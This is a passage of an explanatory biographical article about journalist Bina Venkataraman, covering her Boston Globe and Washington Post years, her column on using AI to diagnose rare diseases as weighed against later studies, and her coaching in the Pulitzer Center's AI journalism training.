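On December 20, 2021, Venkataraman announced that she would step down as editorial page editor on January 21, 2022. Kennedy (2021), in *Bina Venkataraman to step down as the Globe's editorial page editor*, called her short tenure stunning. He did not find it entirely unexpected, because she had taken leave that autumn during the Boston mayoral campaign. Her Shorenstein Center biography lists that election among the events whose coverage she oversaw, but because of her leave, she can have overseen coverage of only part of the campaign.

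She stayed as editor-at-large, writing for the Globe and advising The Emancipator, and still had that title in May 2022. Accounts of her time at the paper therefore end at different dates. Some use the announcement at the end of 2021, and others use her departure from the editor's post or from the Globe altogether. The second Pulitzer citation also came in May 2022, for work the board had published while she was in charge.

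Her December memo suggests that Kennedy was partly right to forecast a more scientific opinion section. It mentions a series on longevity with MIT's AgeLab, expert articles on the UN climate conference in Glasgow, readers' letters on geoengineering and features on artificial intelligence. The prize juries, however, recognised her section for work on zoning and presidential power, which are traditional editorial-page subjects.

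### Columnist at the Washington Post

In a December 2022 notice reprinted in Talking Biz News' *Media Moves*, The Washington Post announced that Venkataraman would join as a columnist "to write about the future". Her earlier writing for the paper included a September 2019 essay, "Why we still need climate optimism".

At the Globe, Venkataraman managed a board that published unsigned editorials, so readers cannot take them as her personal opinions in the same way as her later columns for the Post. Those columns, including the ones on artificial intelligence, state only her own views.

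She later also became the Post's editor-at-large for strategy and innovation. The Albright Institute biography gives both titles and calls her the paper's "inaugural Columnist of the Future". It does not say when she took the second role, what she did in it, or whether it gave her any authority over the opinion section.

A columnist still depends on an owner's willingness to publish. In 2020 Kennedy had contrasted the Henrys, who chose their own editorial page editor, with Jeff Bezos, the Amazon founder, who had left the Post's in place when he bought the paper. That contrast no longer held by February 2025, when Bezos announced that the opinion section would promote personal liberties and free markets and would not publish opposing views on them. Ruth Marcus, who had worked at the Post for four decades, resigned in March. Folkenflik (2025) reported in *Top Washington Post columnist resigns,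 accusing publisher of killing piece* that Marcus accused the publisher, Will Lewis, of stopping a column that criticised the change.

Many more people left that summer, when the Post offered buyouts. The economics columnist Catherine Rampell took one in July, according to *Econ columnist Rampell taking Washington Post buyout* (Roush, 2025). In mid-August, *The WaPo's Opinion Odyssey* (Darcy, 2025) described an exodus and a tense standoff between the paper and Karen Attiah, a columnist who had stayed. In the autumn, Semafor's *Washington Post economics columnist moves to The Bulwark* reported that the Post was hiring several new opinion writers, three of them conservatives, while cutting senior staff, including its longtime local opinion columnist.

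Venkataraman left in August 2025, between Rampell's buyout and the autumn hires. The timing is not evidence that she took a buyout or objected to the new direction.

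## Her writing and work on artificial intelligence

While at the Washington Post, Venkataraman wrote at least two columns about artificial intelligence. In *Can AI solve medical mysteries?* (November 2023), she argued that AI could almost certainly improve the diagnosis of rare diseases if people learned how far to trust it.

Venkataraman wrote that because primary care doctors are so hard to find, people look up their symptoms on Google, as she had done for a cough, a sore wrist and a jellyfish sting. Chatbots make this more powerful because a patient can enter several findings together, such as a raised inflammation marker and pain in the left heel, and get possible explanations in plain language.

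Her example was a boy who had seen 17 doctors about chronic pain. His mother entered his medical information into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it as a child grows. A neurosurgeon in Michigan then confirmed underlying spina bifida that surgery could help. This is a single success, and families whose chatbot was wrong rarely make the news. She had better reasons than this case for optimism about rare diseases.

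### Why doctors miss rare diseases

Thousands of rare diseases together affect an estimated 30 million Americans. Isaac Kohane, who chairs the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, told Venkataraman that most clinicians have never seen or even heard of many of them. Doctors learn to consider common explanations first, which works well for nearly all patients but not for those with rare diseases.

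Venkataraman's niece was born with floppy muscles and difficulty sucking, classic signs of Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects growth, appetite and learning. A test exists, but none of the girl's doctors recognised the signs, and no one diagnosed her until she was five, according to Advisory Board's *Have a medical mystery?*, a summary of the column for health care workers.

The niece only needed someone to think of the disease, so a chatbot that makes mistakes can still be useful. If it lists ten conditions and one is right, a doctor can test for it. The nine wrong suggestions cost money and cause worry, but they do little lasting harm as long as someone checks them.

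The second use Venkataraman described for AI was rereading medical records. In her book she had argued that people often fail to act on information they already have, and this happens with some medical records. She cited the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of research centres, supported by the US National Institutes of Health, that takes on patients nobody else could diagnose. She wrote that the network's expert reviewers can diagnose as many as 11 percent of the patients referred each year just by looking closely at lab results and doctors' notes. To speed up this reading, Kohane was training a language model with Matt Might, a computer scientist who had lost a son to a rare disease.

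Her 11 percent figure may be too high. In the network's first major results, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2018, clinical review alone produced 15 of 132 diagnoses, which is also 11 percent. The network had fully evaluated 382 patients and received 1,519 referrals. If her figure comes from those results, it is a share of diagnosed patients, and clinical review alone diagnosed about 1 percent of all referred patients.

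A third use was finding patients who resemble each other. Finding an unusual mutation in one child proves little, since everyone carries harmless ones. If unrelated children share both the mutation and the symptoms, researchers have good reason to suspect that the mutation causes the symptoms. Networks of linked medical databases already matched patients by gene, and Venkataraman expected AI to match them by symptoms before anyone knew which gene was responsible. Her example was SHEPHERD, a neural network from Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard. It looks for similar patients and, once a patient's genome has been sequenced, picks out the genes most likely to be causing the disease.

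### What she asked of governments and companies

Venkataraman worried that patients would trust chatbots over their doctors, and that chatbots would invent evidence about the safety of vaccines or the benefits of bogus treatments. She pointed out that AI companies would not say what data they had trained their models on. If the medical literature in that data mostly describes one population, the chatbots' advice may be worse for everyone else, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is.

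She proposed several remedies, as Advisory Board reports:

- Governments should require companies to disclose the sources of training data for commercial chatbots that people use for medical advice.
- Regulation should protect patients' privacy when AI systems use their health records.
- Independent researchers should evaluate the medical advice that the models give.
- Medical boards and associations should certify particular models, so that patients know which ones to trust.

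Of these, independent evaluation would probably help patients most. A list of data sources can reveal an obvious gap, but patients can't use it to check whether an answer is right. Certification is attractive but hard to keep current, because a certificate applies to one version of a model and companies replace their models every few months.

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI about two weeks before the column appeared. It required federal health agencies to set up a task force on AI and a way to track clinical errors involving AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

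Venkataraman ends the column by writing that sick people most need "compassion, curiosity and care", which humans at their best still provide better than machines.

### How the argument has held up

Cathy Shyr and colleagues at Vanderbilt University have since tested this directly, using 90 cases from Kohane's network that doctors had solved between November 2016 and April 2024. The typical patient had fallen ill at about seven months old and waited 7.6 years for a diagnosis. The researchers gave the clinical summary that the network prepares when it takes on a patient to two language models, ChatGPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and asked each for a list of possible conditions. Two doctors checked each list against the final diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements.

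ChatGPT's list contained the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3 percent) and Llama's for 9 (10 percent), according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025). The network's own experts had made the correct diagnosis for 5 (5.6 percent) after reviewing the same kind of information. The doctors judged ChatGPT's suggestions helpful in 21 cases and Llama's in 15. ChatGPT took about five seconds and cost about three cents per case.

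This supports Venkataraman's claim about rereading records, because the models beat specialists at a task that specialists do slowly and at great expense. But the lead was only seven patients, and ChatGPT missed the exact diagnosis in 78 of 90 cases. The results are also already dated, since OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model two weeks before the study came out in August 2025.

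The models in the study also received a clear summary written by professionals, which a worried parent does not have. A randomised trial by researchers at Oxford, first released in 2025, suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of the test cases, which described everyday illnesses. Members of the public using the same chatbots did so in about a third of cases, no better than people using their usual methods. The chatbot users left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion. The evidence is therefore stronger for clinicians using AI than for the self-diagnosis that opened Venkataraman's column.

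Hospitals have since used AI on unsolved cases. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) describes a project at Boston Children's Hospital that uses an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The model analyzes a patient's genetic data, proposes a mutation that might explain the illness and sets out its reasoning. Geneticists then test the proposed explanation.

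The team, which included the geneticist Catherine Brownstein, first tested the model on 20 cases with known diagnoses. After a shaky start it got 19 right, and in the remaining case it turned out to have found a second diagnosis that the doctors had missed. The team then gave it 376 unsolved cases, and its output led to diagnoses in 18 of them, just under 5 percent.

The drop from 20 out of 20 to fewer than one in 20 is less bad than it looks, because specialists had already failed to diagnose these patients and some may have diseases that nobody has yet described. But it does show that a score on solved cases is a poor guide to performance on unsolved ones. It is also unclear how many of the 18 diagnoses depended on the model. Researchers discover new disease genes every year, so reanalysing old genetic data without a model also produces some new diagnoses, though few hospitals have the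 staff to do this often. Brownstein spent six years of her doctoral work on a single family.

Brownstein is not neutral, since her team works with OpenAI and The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Gene Hunting with o1-pro* introduces her as the winner of a ChatGPT Pro grant. She was sceptical at first, though. Spichak cautions that language models often make errors and that this one still needs a clinician working with it. The hospital has not yet measured how many false leads the model produces or whether it changes patients' care.

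ThinkRare, an algorithm from the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, comes closest to what might have helped Venkataraman's niece. It uses criteria chosen by experts to scan the hospital's electronic records for children who may have a rare disease, and flags them for a specialist. It does not try to name the disease. Specialists have made 21 new diagnoses this way. Spichak gives a success rate of 70 percent, which implies that only about 30 children had completed the process.

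One of them was Antony, a ten-year-old boy who has an extremely rare condition called Chung-Jansen syndrome. Testing showed that his brothers and mother have it too. The greatest benefit for the family was help at school that they could not get before, so a diagnosis can be worth having even when it brings no treatment.

Two of Venkataraman's worries have proved sound. ThinkRare's project manager acknowledges that the hospital's data is worse for children who are not white or who live in rural areas. People also trust AI too much, and this includes doctors as well as patients. In a recent study, Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country found that doctors stuck with an AI's judgement even after new clinical information showed it was wrong. She expects such errors to be harder to spot in rare diseases, where the evidence is poorer. This weakens the case for using a fallible chatbot,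 because that case relies on doctors to check the chatbot's suggestions.

### AI that seems human

In May 2024 Venkataraman discussed humanlike chatbots with two other Post columnists, Josh Tyrangiel and Amanda Ripley, on the opinion section's podcast Impromptu. OpenAI had demonstrated an expressive new voice for ChatGPT two weeks earlier. The three asked whether people need a clearer line between themselves and technology now that companies make chatbots act and sound human. The episode's description, the Washington Post's *Do we actually want AI that seems human?* (2024), does not give any columnist's individual answer.

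Tyrangiel is clearly enthusiastic about AI in his columns, and in one he proposed letting it remake the whole US government. There is no reason to assume that Venkataraman shares his enthusiasm. Her closest statement on the subject comes at the end of her medical column, where she says people are still better at caring for the sick.

The Post listed her second AI column, "When technology of the future traps people in the past", alongside the episode. The title suggests a concern with systems that judge people by old records, such as past debts or arrests, but this is a guess from the wording alone.

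Her policy proposals in the medical column concern health care. Neither that column nor her biographies give her position on regulating AI in general, its effect on elections or the risk that it could cause a catastrophe.

### Teaching editors to cover AI

Venkataraman also helps train other journalists through the AI Spotlight Series. The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds reporting and is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, runs this free programme. It promotes AI accountability reporting, which investigates who builds and uses AI systems, whom they harm and who is held accountable for the harm.

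The Pulitzer Center divides the courses into three tracks. The first introduces AI to reporters on any desk who know little about it, such as an education reporter whose local schools have started to use it. They learn some history, basic terms such as "neural network" and how to recognise a good accountability story.

The second is for reporters who spend much of their time on technology. They meet for six hours over three days, with homework in between. The first day covers how developers train a model and how to test data for bias. On the second day, reporters learn to investigate governments and document harm to communities. The third day covers generative AI and the companies behind it, including how to cultivate sources inside them. Reporters can then pitch their own investigations and get advice on them.

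The third track, which the Shorenstein Center links with Venkataraman, is for editors. Editors rarely report stories themselves, but they choose which ones to commission and how to present them. The course teaches them to distinguish types of AI story and to question a pitch before accepting it. They also study framing, headlines and artwork, because a picture of a menacing robot can make even a careful article misleading. Other lessons cover clichés and jargon.

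The Pulitzer Center says the programme aims to help journalists hold companies and governments accountable "while avoiding both hype and unnecessary alarmism". Venkataraman's medical column fits that description fairly well, though an editor from the course might still have asked her how many chatbot users get a wrong answer for each one who, like the boy with tethered cord syndrome, gets a correct one.

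Her part in the programme is fairly small. Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered AI for MIT Technology Review and The Atlantic, led the design with several colleagues, and Venkataraman is not among the designers. The programme lists her as a coach, while her Pulitzer Center biography describes her as a "guest speaker".

The series had trained nearly 3,000 reporters and editors in seven languages by November 2025, when the Pulitzer Center (2025) released its 14 teaching modules for anyone to use and adapt. That figure measures participation, not whether the participants' coverage improved. Funders include the MacArthur and Ford foundations and the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. The lab's support is slightly awkward for a course about holding AI companies to account, since IBM sells AI.

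### Work since leaving the Post

After leaving the Post in August 2025, Venkataraman moved from writing about AI to helping direct money in her strategy role at the unnamed philanthropic fund. According to her website, the fund invests around the world in an "information ecosystem that serves the public interest" as AI spreads. This seems to mean that it backs organisations that help people get reliable information as AI increasingly produces and filters what they read.

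The website does not give the date she joined. Three organisations published biographies of her after she left the Post without mentioning the job: the Shorenstein Center, the Pulitzer Center, and CoGenerate, a non-profit that brings older and younger people together and has her on its board. The claim rests on her word alone. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but without the fund's name, outsiders cannot tell which newsrooms or companies it supports, or whether any of its money comes from the AI industry.
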